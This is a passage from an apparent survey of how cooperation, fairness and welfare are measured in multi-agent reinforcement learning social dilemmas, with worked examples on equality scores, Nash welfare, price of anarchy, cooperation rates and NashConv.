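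Peace falls when hits remove agents from the game. With 12 agents, 40 hits that each remove an agent for 25 steps take away 1,000 agent-steps, which lowers peace from 12 to 11. The measure does not distinguish an unprovoked attack from the punishment of an agent that overharvests. It is also not useful when the beam fines its target instead of removing it, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. They left peace out and, for Clean Up, measured how much waste the agents removed.

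None of these measures discounts later rewards, although the agents learn to maximize discounted returns. Perolat and colleagues used γ = 0.99, at which an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of an apple now. A group can therefore lose most of its later apples with little effect on each agent's discounted return from the start of the episode.

### Minimum return, Nash welfare and an example with four agents

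Two other measures combine the amount of reward with its distribution. The minimum return is the return of the worst-off agent. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses the minimum return as an objective when searching for programs that do well in gridworld dilemmas. Nash welfare is the product of all returns or, in many papers, their geometric mean (the Nth root of the product). Both versions rank outcomes in the same order, as *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) points out. For a given total, Nash welfare is highest when all returns are equal.

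The table compares three groups of four agents.

| Group | Returns | Total | Equality | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 37, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 0.325 | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 14, 14, 14, 2 | 44 | 0.795 | 8.6 | 2 |

In group B, the top agent's return differs by 36 from each of the other three. The double sum counts each difference twice, which gives 2 × 3 × 36 = 216. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so the group's equality is 1 − 216/320 = 0.325.

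Group C has the highest total, while group A ranks first on the other three measures. A and B have the same total, although three of the four agents in B earn almost nothing. In C, three agents each get 4 points more than in A and the fourth gets 8 fewer, so whether C is better depends on whether the three agents' gains outweigh the fourth's loss.

A family of measures called generalized Gini welfare makes this judgement explicit. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a weighted sum of the returns, where the weights add up to 1 and lower returns never get less weight than higher ones. Equal weights give the average return, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the minimum. If w is the weight on the worst-off agent, group C scores 14 − 12w and group A scores 10, so C is better if w is below one-third and A is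 better if w is above it.

A group can be perfectly equal and have low welfare. Four agents that earn only 1 each still have the maximum equality score of 1. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Harvest. Selfish learners had an equality of 0.99 but together collected only 0.49 apples per step. Agents that also valued their partner's reward and a fair split had a slightly lower equality of 0.96 but collected 0.72 apples per step. In the Harvest experiments in *Gossip Agents*, the reputation system with the highest average return also produced a noticeably less equal distribution than having no reputations.

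Equality scores also depend on group size. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (2015) gives (N − 1)/N as the largest possible Gini coefficient for non-negative values, so the lowest possible equality is 1/N rather than 0. This minimum is 0.5 for two agents and 0.25 for four, so group B's 0.325 is close to the worst possible score. Wei and colleagues replace N with N − 1 in the denominator so that the scale starts at 0. Under their formula, group B would score 0.1 and group C about 0.73.

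A different weakness of Nash welfare is that a single return of zero makes the whole product zero. This can happen in Clean Up, where a full-time cleaner may pick no apples. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) avoids this by adding 1 to each return before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1 afterwards. The paper reports one Clean Up result of 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65 and another of 1,353 apples with a Nash welfare of 270. The totals differ by only 4 per cent, but the apples are distributed far less evenly in the first result.

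### Negative returns

The equality formula works only if no return is negative, but returns in the Coin Game can be negative. Suppose one player picks up two coins of its own colour and three of the other player's, while the other player picks up two of its own. The first player earns 5, and the second earns 2 − 6 = −4. The differences add up to 18 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, so equality is 1 − 18/4 = −3.5, although the scale is supposed to start at 0.

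If the total is negative, the error goes the other way. Returns of 1 and −2 give an equality of 2.5, which is higher than the score for perfect equality. If the total is zero, the formula divides by zero. The expected total is zero when both players take coins of either colour, so the formula fails for mutual defection, the outcome researchers want to compare with cooperation.

Negative returns also occur in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with fines. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a fine subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that imposes it and 50 from the target's. Wei and colleagues found that untrained agents in Clean Up fined each other so often that returns began negative under every training method. The early part of an equality curve from such an experiment may therefore be meaningless.

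Researchers have tried several repairs:

- *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the average in the denominator. This prevents division by zero but would leave the −3.5 almost unchanged.
- *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) calculates equality from cumulative scores, which are not negative. When it calculates inequality game by game, it leaves out games whose totals are close to zero.
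- *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* uses a modified Gini coefficient, developed by Chen and colleagues, that allows a mixture of positive and negative values.

Adding the same amount to every return also makes the formula usable, but the result depends on the amount added. Adding 5 to the Coin Game returns above gives an equality of 0.59, and adding 10 gives 0.79. With only two players, reporting both returns is simpler.

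Small positive totals cause a milder problem. *OpenSocialJax* warns that the Gini coefficient is less reliable when agents eat few apples. If four agents eat a single apple between them, equality is 0.25, the lowest possible score, although their returns barely differ.

Nash welfare needs non-negative returns too, since the product of −4 and −4 is 16. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* adds 5 to every return in Escape Room, a game in which an agent must work a lever so that others can leave through a door. Adding 5 can change the ranking. Without it, the paper's formula scores returns of 9 and 1 at 3.5, and returns of 4 and 4 at 4. With it, the scores are 9.2 and 9, so the unequal pair ranks higher.

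The total and the minimum don't have this difficulty, but when agents can fine each other, both should be calculated from returns rather than apples eaten. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, agents that disliked earning less than others fined those that took too many apples. This preserved the apples, but the group lost much of the benefit to fines, so the number of apples eaten overstated its welfare.

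### Averaging over episodes

Perolat and colleagues' formulas average efficiency, sustainability and peace over episodes. Their equality formula does not specify whether to average the returns first or to calculate equality for each episode and then average the results.

Averaging each agent's returns over episodes before computing equality or the geometric mean distinguishes turn-taking from fixed roles, which is why *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* does it. Suppose two agents take turns at an unpleasant job, so that their returns are 16 and 4 in one episode and 4 and 16 in the next. In each episode, equality is 0.7 and the geometric mean is 8, but they are 1 and 10 if we first average each agent's returns over both episodes. If the same agent did the job every time, both methods would give 0.7 and 8.

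Even in theory, Nash welfare can depend on whether averaging is done before or after taking the geometric mean. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026), which applies the geometric mean to the rewards of successive rounds, shows that averaging after can never give a higher value than averaging before. A paper that reports Nash welfare should therefore specify which order it used.

Researchers should average returns this way only within a training run. If agent 1 dominates in half of the runs and agent 2 in the other half, averaging across runs makes the agents look equal even though every run was unequal.

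Perolat and colleagues checked whether inequality lasted by tracking the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. That agent lost its advantage later in training on a map with single-entrance regions, where one agent could keep the others out. On a similar map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

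Every measure of welfare rests on assumptions about how one agent's rewards compare with another's. Adding up returns treats a point as worth the same whoever receives it. Measures based on the minimum return or on equality treat two agents with the same return as equally well off. Nash welfare requires only that each agent's returns have a meaningful zero, because it depends on proportional changes, so doubling one agent's return raises the product as much as doubling another's.

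Suppose we multiply the fourth agent's rewards by ten and leave everyone's behaviour unchanged.

| Group | Returns | Total | Equality | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 100 | 130 | 0.48 | 17.8 | 10 |
| B | 37, 1, 1, 10 | 49 | 0.40 | 4.4 | 1 |
| C | 14, 14, 14, 20 | 62 | 0.93 | 15.3 | 14 |

Group A now replaces C as the group with the highest total, and C replaces A in first place on equality and the minimum. Only the geometric mean keeps the original order, because rescaling one agent's rewards multiplies all three groups' geometric means by the same factor.

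*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives scale invariance as a reason to use Nash welfare, but describes it as invariance to multiplying all agents' utilities by the same constant, a property that total utility shares. Unlike total utility, Nash welfare ranks outcomes the same way even when a single agent's rewards are rescaled. Adding a constant to that agent's rewards can change the Nash welfare ranking, but does not change the ranking by total utility.

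Comparing agents' returns seems natural in most gridworlds, where an apple gives every agent a reward of 1, but it is harder to justify when agents have different abilities or payoffs. In its experiments with such agents, *Fairness over Equality* reports results separately for each type, so readers can see which type gained.

When agents exchange rewards, the total return stays the same, but equality, the minimum return and Nash welfare change. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, for example, the full-time cleaner earned nothing before the exchange and something after it. A paper that uses reward sharing therefore needs to state whether its measures use returns from before or after the exchange.

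### The price of anarchy

Low total welfare may mean that the agents learned badly, or that self-interested agents are stuck in a poor equilibrium. The price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 and mutual defection gives 2. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 3. If it is repeated with γ = 0.9, grim trigger makes constant cooperation an equilibrium, and the price of stability falls to 1. The price of anarchy is still 3, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium and no equilibrium can be worse, since each player can guarantee itself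 1 per round by defecting. The difference between the two ratios shows how much the players could gain by reaching a better equilibrium without any change to the rewards.

Garrido-Merchán recommends calculating the price of anarchy before blaming the learning algorithm. In his view, a shortfall equal to this ratio results from letting agents act independently, and only a larger one is a failure of learning. This is sound advice for games that researchers can solve, but in a gridworld they usually know neither the highest possible welfare nor the equilibria. They can divide the best known score by the score of some trained agents to get a similar ratio, but they can't use it to evaluate equilibria unless the agents have reached one. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, for example, describes its programs' cooperation as a result of joint optimization, not as an equilibrium.

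The ratio is also uninformative if the worst equilibrium has zero welfare, as in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up, where no agent gains by being the only cleaner. The price of anarchy is then infinite, however good the other equilibria are.

### Normalized scores

A total of 400 apples may be excellent on one map and poor on another. To compare results across environments, researchers can normalize a welfare score W between a floor F and a ceiling C:

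normalized score = (W − F) / (C − F)

A score of 0 means the group did no better than the floor, and a score of 1 means it reached the ceiling. Both reference points need to be chosen carefully.

When a group's score is rescaled so that the floor is 0 and the best agents' score is 1, the floor is usually the score of random or selfish agents. These two scores can differ greatly, as they did in Perolat and colleagues' Commons Harvest. Suppose random agents score 100, selfish agents 45 and the best agents 105. A group that scores 90 then gets 0.75 if selfish agents are the floor, but −2 if random agents are.

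In a small game, researchers can calculate the maximum group score exactly, so a normalized score shows how close the agents came to it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, for example, reports 72 per cent of the optimum for Escape Room. In larger environments, researchers often use the best score found so far instead, or the score of agents trained on common reward, which in Clean Up is well below the best known result. A normalized score of 1 then means only that the agents matched this reference score, which may be below the true maximum.

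When researchers discover a higher ceiling for an environment, all earlier normalized scores for that environment fall. This does not change how methods rank within the environment, but it can change how they rank by average score across environments. In the following example, the floor is 0 in both environments. Researchers discover that the ceiling in the first is 1,000 rather than 500, while the ceiling in the second stays at 100.

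| Method | Score in first environment | Score in second environment | Average with old ceiling | Average with new ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Y | 300 | 75 | 0.675 | 0.525 |

A different floor or ceiling can move method Y ahead of method X in the normalized results, even though neither method has changed. Papers should therefore give the raw scores, the floor and the ceiling along with any normalized result, so that others can recalculate it.

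Evaluators can also normalize each agent's return before adding the returns up, so that the total doesn't depend on the scale of any one agent's rewards. Instead of assuming that a point is worth the same to every agent, this assumes that moving from floor to ceiling is worth the same to every agent.

### Is there a consensus?

In 2023, Du and colleagues found that researchers studying social dilemmas agreed that the collective return was important but had "little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness". A few studies shared measures such as equality and sustainability, but most other measures were specific to one task or method.

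Papers from 2025 and 2026 have partly converged on the same measures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* both use the four measures of Perolat and colleagues, and *Gossip Agents* adds only one to them, the share of beam shots that hit agents with a bad reputation. Other recent papers choose different sets of measures.

| Work | Amount of reward | Distribution of reward | Other measures |
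|---|---|---|---|
| *Gossip Agents* | Average per agent | Equality | Sustainability, peace, accuracy of punishment |
| *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* | Efficiency | Equality, minimum | Sustainability, peace |
| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* | Total | Minimum, Nash welfare | Sustainability in Commons Harvest, exit rates in Escape Room |
| *Fairness over Equality* | Average per agent | Results by type of agent | Sustainability, number of agents hit |
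| *OpenSocialJax* | Average per agent | Gini coefficient | Evenness of cleaning |

Du and colleagues' finding therefore still holds in part. Some version of the group's total reward is standard, and most of these papers report sustainability, but there is no agreed measure of how fairly a group divides its rewards.

The evenness of cleaning in *OpenSocialJax* measures how evenly agents divide work rather than reward. With five agents, it ranges from 1, when a single agent does all the cleaning, to 5, when all contribute equally. Wei and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar measure, which replaces the returns in their equality formula with counts of how often each agent used its cleaning beam. It is 0 when one agent does all the work and 1 when all do the same amount.

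They tested it on pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Agents that valued both their partner's reward and a fair split scored 0.74. Agents trained on the pair's average reward scored 0, because one agent in each pair did all the cleaning. Both kinds of pair cleaned about equally often in total, but the pairs with a single cleaner collected 42 per cent less reward.

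However, an even division of work is not always better for the group. In Hughes and colleagues' best Clean Up groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, and the collective return was high. Equal returns also don't imply equal work. Wei and colleagues also trained agents with an aversion to unequal rewards, and the agents' returns evened out mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the cleaner, not because it cleaned more.

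## How is cooperative behaviour measured?

A high total return shows that a group did well, but not that its members cooperated. To support a claim about behaviour, researchers have to decide which acts are cooperative and count them. In matrix games, the cooperative action is part of the game's definition, so the main difficulty is summarizing a long record of play. In gridworlds, researchers also have to define cooperation themselves, and many definitions count agents as cooperative when they are only playing badly.

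### Cooperation rates in matrix games

The overall cooperation rate is the share of both players' actions that are cooperative, whereas the rate of mutual cooperation is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. The four pairs in the table below play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and each pair has an overall cooperation rate of 50 per cent.

| Pair | Mutual cooperation | Average payoffs |
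|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even rounds | 50% | 2, 2 |
| The players take turns, one cooperating while the other defects | 0% | 2.5, 2.5 |
| One always cooperates and the other always defects | 0% | 0, 5 |
| Each tosses a coin in every round | 25% | 2.25, 2.25 |

The rate of mutual cooperation distinguishes some of these pairs, but it is zero both when the players take turns cooperating and when one exploits the other. Reporting each player's own cooperation rate would distinguish these two pairs (50 and 50 per cent for the first, 100 and 0 for the second), but it would not show how either player responds to its partner.

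To measure cooperative behaviour, researchers use four conditional probabilities of an agent cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the next table, CD means that the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and DC means the reverse. An agent playing win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1993, repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1.

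| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the pair that takes turns, each agent defects after CD and cooperates after DC, as two tit-for-tat players do after one of them defects by mistake. In the pair where one agent exploits the other, the exploited agent keeps cooperating after CD, so its partner's defections don't change its behaviour.

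A researcher estimates each probability by dividing the number of times the agent cooperated after an outcome by the number of times that outcome occurred. If two agents cooperate in every round, the other three outcomes never occur, so three of the four estimates are undefined and the record fits every policy in the table equally well. Outcomes that occur only a few times provide little more information. An agent that defected after all four CD rounds in a record may be a strict retaliator, but an agent that chooses at random with equal probability after CD would do the same one time in sixteen.

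Occasional random actions fill some of the gaps. If two unconditional cooperators each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, CD and DC should each occur about ten times over 1,000 rounds, but there is only about a one in ten chance that DD occurs at all. With a simple network, the researcher can instead enter a DD outcome directly and read off the probability of cooperating. This shows how the frozen policy would respond, but it is weak evidence that the agent learned the response, because an outcome that hardly ever occurred in training hardly ever affected the agent's reward. If the network has a memory longer than one round, its response also depends on earlier rounds, and the four probabilities are averages over different histories.

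Pooling training runs can make agents appear to reciprocate when they don't. Suppose agents always cooperate in 50 runs and always defect in 50 others. In the pooled record, agents cooperate after every round of mutual cooperation and defect after every round of mutual defection, which looks like tit-for-tat, although no agent in any run responds to its partner. Researchers should therefore calculate conditional probabilities separately for each agent in each run, and leave them blank for outcomes that never occurred in that run.

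### Classing whole policies as cooperative or defecting

Because no single action in a gridworld counts as cooperating, Leibo and colleagues proposed measuring some aspect of behaviour over a whole episode and classifying policies by the result. For example, if α is a policy's level of aggression, the policy is cooperative when α is below a threshold α_c and defecting when α is above another threshold α_d. Policies between the two thresholds belong to neither class.

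"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" measures aggression in Gathering as the number of times an agent fires its beam, divided by the time for which both agents are in play. For Wolfpack, it uses the average number of wolves present at a capture. It gives no numerical threshold for either game, so later researchers have no cut-off to apply to their own agents. For its payoff tables, the paper classifies policies by training environment rather than by measured behaviour, so an agent trained under scarcity would count as a defector even if it stayed peaceful.

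The beam rate also depends on how accurately an agent shoots. Suppose two agents each fire 20 times in a 1,000-step episode. One always misses, so both players stay in play throughout and its rate is 20/1,000 = 0.02. The other hits its rival often enough to keep it out of the game for 600 steps, so its rate is 20/400 = 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 would put the two agents in different classes even though they fired equally often.

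Exploration also raises the rate of beam firing. The agents in Gathering had eight actions, one of which fired the beam, and during training they acted at random with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1. Even an agent that never chose to fire would have fired in 12.5 per cent of steps at the start and 1.25 per cent at the end. This is a good reason to take such measurements from frozen policies.

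In Wolfpack, two different policies lead to joint captures. The wolves either meet first and hunt together, or one finds the prey and waits for the other. Counting the wolves at each capture correctly treats both as cooperation, but it also includes wolves that are nearby by accident. Leibo and colleagues found more wolves per capture when they enlarged the area in which a wolf shares the reward, and they took this as a sign of greater cooperation. But some of the increase would occur even if the wolves behaved the same way. The area is a diamond that covers 13 squares at a radius of 2 and 41 at a radius of 4, so a wolf wandering at random is about three times as likely to be inside the larger one.

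### Counting a task-specific act

The other solution is to choose one act that helps the group and count how often agents do it. Guo and colleagues did this for each game in *SocialJax* because returns alone do not fully describe what agents do.

| Environment | What they count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Coins of the agent's own colour | An agent that takes every coin takes all of its own |
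| Commons Harvest | Apples left on the map | Agents that cannot find apples leave many |
| Clean Up | River tiles cleaned | Too few cleaners can work hard without making apples grow |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined | An agent that starts on gold and finds no helper scores nothing |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten | The same agents may also eat mushrooms that harm everyone |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received | An agent that never gives can receive the most |
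| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected | The agent may hold even more "defect" tokens |

In the Coin Game, the share of an agent's coins that match its colour is more informative than the number that match. Suppose 100 coins appear, half in each colour. If two cooperative agents each collect only the 50 coins of their own colour, each earns 50 and has a share of 100 per cent. If one agent takes all 100 coins while its partner stands idle, it also collects 50 matching coins, but its share is 50 per cent, and it earns 100 while its partner loses 100.

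The same problem arises in Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, where an agent's probability of cooperating depends on the proportions of its tokens. An agent with 10 "cooperate" and 30 "defect" tokens has twice as many "cooperate" tokens as an agent with 5 and no "defect" tokens, but it cooperates only 25% of the time, while the other always cooperates. In Guo and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5 and the cooperator −1. When these two agents meet, the first has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5, and the second has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.

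In Mushrooms, the count leaves out orange and green mushrooms, though both affect the group's reward. Each orange mushroom eaten reduces the reward of all five agents by 0.2, so eating 30 of them cancels the gain of 30 from eating 10 blue ones. A blue mushroom gives the group 3 and immobilizes the eater for 20 steps while it digests, and a green one gives 2 and immobilizes the eater for 15. That is 0.15 per step of digestion for blue and 0.13 for green, so a group that eats only green mushrooms contributes almost as much per step as one that eats only blue, but has a count of zero.

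### More apples left, fewer apples eaten

Count-based measures and welfare conflict most clearly in the open version of Commons Harvest. Agents that Guo and colleagues trained to be altruistic left 37.67 apples on the map, compared with 23.68 for agents trained on common reward. By this measure, the altruistic agents were much more cooperative, but their return was about 255, compared with 420 ± 35 for the common-reward agents.

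The two returns come from separate tables, which appear to use the same scale for Commons Harvest but not for every game. Both tables include selfish agents, whose returns should be similar if the scales match. In the open version of Commons Harvest they are 80 and 67, and in the other two versions they also differ by less than 20 per cent. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, however, they are 23 and 144, and the returns of the most prosocial agents differ by a factor of four. For Commons Harvest, the direction of the difference between the two returns being compared is probably reliable, and Guo and colleagues also say that leaving apples lowered the group's return. The size of the difference is less certain because the altruistic agents' return has no margin of error.

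The training objective helps to explain the result. The researchers used social value orientation, a method that gives each agent a target for how its own reward should compare with everyone else's. If r is the agent's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, the agent maximizes

U = r − w × |θ_target − arctan(r̄ / r)|

where w sets the strength of the preference. When everyone earns the same, the angle is 45°. The altruistic agents had a target of 90°, which an agent reaches only if the others earn something and it earns nothing. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by leaving an apple, even if nobody else ever eats it.

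Leaving apples helps the group only up to a point. In this version, an apple regrows in an empty spot with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three apples are nearby, 0.005 if two are, 0.001 if one is, and 0 if none are. As a simplified example, suppose a patch has ten spots that all count as neighbours, and agents pick each new apple as soon as it appears.

| Apples left standing | Empty spots | Chance of regrowth per spot | Harvest over 1,000 steps |
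|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.025 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.025 | 175 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 40 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.001 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The harvest is largest when agents leave three apples standing. Agents that leave nine harvest one-seventh as much. The best number depends on the implementation. Under the rule of Perolat and colleagues, where the probability of regrowth keeps rising until five apples are nearby, the same patch would yield the most with five left standing.

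Poor learning is a less convincing explanation, because Guo and colleagues searched for the value of w that worked best at 90°, and the altruistic agents earned 1,411 in Clean Up, compared with 970 for agents on common reward. An agent that gives up its own reward in Clean Up can spend the time cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. In Commons Harvest, an agent gives up reward by leaving apples that may add nothing to the next harvest.

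### Incompetence that looks like restraint

An agent may leave an apple to protect the patch, or because it has not yet learned to find apples efficiently. Counting the apples left does not show which. This makes the training runs of Perolat and colleagues hard to interpret from scores alone. In those runs, the group did well at first, then stripped the map and later recovered.

The researchers call the first 900 or so episodes naïvety. During these episodes, the agents grew more peaceful as they learned that firing the beam brought no immediate benefit. Someone who stopped the experiment at episode 500 could have reported that the group was efficient, increasingly peaceful and conserving its resource. Only the sustainability score showed a problem, falling steadily as the agents became better at harvesting. In the next phase, called tragedy, the apples were gone about 500 steps into the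 episode.

In the final phase, maturity, apples again survived to the end of the episode, this time because agents kept removing each other from the game. The surviving apples may be in areas that some agents keep others out of, as happened in a related experiment where Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent drove the others out of one part of the map, harvested sustainably there and earned more than they did, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest. Counting apples over the whole map would make the group look restrained, even though only one agent showed restraint and could do so only because it had excluded the others.

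Inexperience can make an agent look aggressive rather than cooperative. An untrained agent in Gathering fires its beam in one step out of eight, so it counts as highly aggressive when aggression is measured by beam rate. Skill can also lower measured aggression. Leibo and colleagues found that Gathering agents defected less when they learned from a larger store of past experience, probably because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim.

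### Effort without a result

In Clean Up, a researcher can count how often agents fire the cleaning beam or how many tiles they clean. Counting tiles is better, since a shot at clean water removes nothing. But cleaning a tile does not necessarily make apples grow. Apple growth is zero while pollution is above one threshold, rises linearly as pollution falls below it, and reaches its maximum at a lower threshold. Suppose these thresholds are 40 per cent and 0 per cent in a river of 100 tiles. Cleaning 30 tiles to go from 80 dirty tiles to 50 produces no apples, while cleaning 20 to go from 40 to 20 raises growth from zero to half of the maximum.

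The timing of cleaning matters just as much. In Guo and colleagues' version, the river stays clean for 50 steps, after which one tile becomes polluted with probability one-half at each step. About 475 tiles become polluted in an episode of 1,000 steps, provided the river never fills up. The number of tiles cleaned is the number polluted minus the number still dirty at the end. A group that keeps the river clean throughout can therefore clean as many tiles as one that lets the apples stop growing and clears the river just before the episode ends.

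Such wasted effort occurs in practice, as in the Clean Up groups with only one or two cooperators. The count of the cooperators' cleaning is still evidence of what they had learned to do, but the returns show that their groups did not benefit.

### Measures built around a proposed mechanism

A paper that proposes a mechanism for promoting cooperation, such as gifts or sanctions, may measure success by how much agents use it. This shows whether the agents adopted the mechanism but not whether they cooperated.

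This can go wrong in Gift Refinement. Suppose two agents each give two tokens to the other, and the tokens triple on arrival. Each agent receives 6 tokens and earns 6. If one agent instead gives four tokens and gets none back, its partner receives 12 and earns 12. The group receives 12 tokens and earns 12 in both cases, although only the first involves any exchange. The count of tokens received is even worse for individual agents, because the agent that kept everything scores highest. Guo and colleagues use this count to judge whether agents trust each other, but an agent's own count reflects how much others gave it. Recording who gave to whom would solve this.

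Counts of sanctions have a similar problem, because agents may use a sanction for other purposes. In the experiments of Perolat and colleagues, agents first learned to shoot the beam when apples were scarce, to stop rivals from taking apples they could take themselves. Hits became more frequent just as the apples recovered, so a researcher who had introduced the beam as a punishment for overharvesting could present the pattern as evidence that punishment works. Frequent sanctions may also reflect only random behaviour, like the fines among Wei and colleagues' untrained agents.

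Mechanism-specific counts also make comparisons unfair. Agents in a baseline without a gift action send no gifts, however well they cooperate in other ways, so researchers need at least one measure that applies to every method they compare. They can also test a mechanism's effect by removing it. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, their agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, which shows that the beam mattered. Removing agents at random at the same rate would test whether the beam mattered only because it reduced the number of harvesters.

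### Controls

The natural baseline for a count of cooperative actions is the score of a group of agents that act at random. Random agents often score well above zero. In the Coin Game, about half of the coins a random agent collects are its own colour. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, a random agent picks up both kinds of token in roughly the proportions in which they appear. If a trained group scores no better than random agents, the count is not evidence that the group learned to cooperate.

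The baseline has to come from the same map as the results it is compared with. Perolat and colleagues designed the large map in their main experiment so that one agent alone could not strip it of apples, and random agents left plenty there. On their small map, a single random agent sometimes took every apple.

Training an agent alone tests whether the learning algorithm can discover restraint. With no one else on the map, an agent benefits from conserving apples, so if it overharvests, that suggests it has failed to learn. On the small map, a single agent learned a sustainable, near-optimal policy, so the collapse in the group experiment was probably due to the presence of other harvesters. This control does not work for tasks that an agent can't do alone, such as mining gold.

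Reporting the count beside the returns guards against the errors in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, where a high count accompanied a mediocre or worthless result. This check misses naïve agents, because their count and returns are both high. Researchers can test such agents' competence by placing the frozen agents on a map where apples grow back so fast that quick harvesting does no harm. Agents that harvest quickly there but hold back when apples are scarce are adjusting to how many apples are available, while agents that are slow on both maps may just be poor harvesters.

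## Would any agent gain by deviating?

To find out whether an agent would earn more by defecting, a researcher has to freeze its partners' policies and search for the agent's best response, because neither a high return nor a high count of cooperative acts shows this. In a gridworld the search can't be exhaustive, so the result depends on how well the researcher searches.

### Gain from deviating and NashConv

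Let uᵢ(π) be the expected return of agent i when every agent follows its policy in the set π. If bᵢ is a best response to the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ, the agent's gain from deviating is

δᵢ(π) = uᵢ(bᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

The most an agent can gain by deviating is never negative, because the agent can always keep its current policy. In a Nash equilibrium, this gain is zero for every agent. In an approximate (ε-Nash) equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε. The sum of all the agents' gains is called NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, includes this measure.

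A low NashConv doesn't show that agents are cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two unconditional cooperators could each gain 2 per round by defecting, so their NashConv is 4. If one of them always defects instead, it has nothing to gain by deviating, and the cooperator could gain only 1 by defecting too. NashConv therefore falls to 1 even though one agent is exploiting the other. The sum is also the same whether ten agents could each gain 0.1 or a single agent could gain 1, so researchers should report the individual gains as well.

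Many papers report "exploitability", which has no single definition. *OpenSpiel* and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divide NashConv by the number of players, while *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the largest gain of any one player. The word comes from research on two-player zero-sum games, where a deviator's gain equals its opponent's loss. In a social dilemma the gain and the loss differ, as *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) points out for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects against an unconditional cooperator gains 2 per round, but its partner loses 3.

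### How small is a small gain?

A gain of 0.1 can be large or small depending on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gain by ten, and a discounted total at γ = 0.9 is ten times the average per round, so the same incentive to deviate can be reported as 2 or as 20. It is useful to compare the gain with how much more agents earn from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, this difference is 2 per round for each player, so a gain of 0.02 per round is 1 per cent of the benefit of cooperation.

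A small gain on this scale does not show that the agents are close to an exact equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán warns that the payoffs of an ε-equilibrium may differ from those of every exact equilibrium by much more than ε. For example, if both players use grim trigger in a prisoner's dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, without discounting, each earns 300. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which earns 302, a gain of 0.02 per round. Yet in every exact equilibrium of this game, the players defect throughout and earn 1 per round instead of 3.

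Many gridworld episodes have a fixed length, so agents that can tell how much time is left may have an incentive to defect near the end. A researcher who finds such an incentive can still usefully claim, for example, that no agent can gain more than 1 per cent of its return by deviating, without calling the policies an equilibrium.

### Deviations from the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Discounted totals are easier to compare with the payoff table if we convert them into a weighted average per round, (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where r₀ is the payoff in the first round. At γ = 0.9, the first round has a weight of 0.1 and all later rounds together have a weight of 0.9. An agent that always defects against grim trigger therefore averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

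The table shows what an agent earns on average with each of three simple policies. The last column compares its best possible average with the 3 it earns by cooperating.

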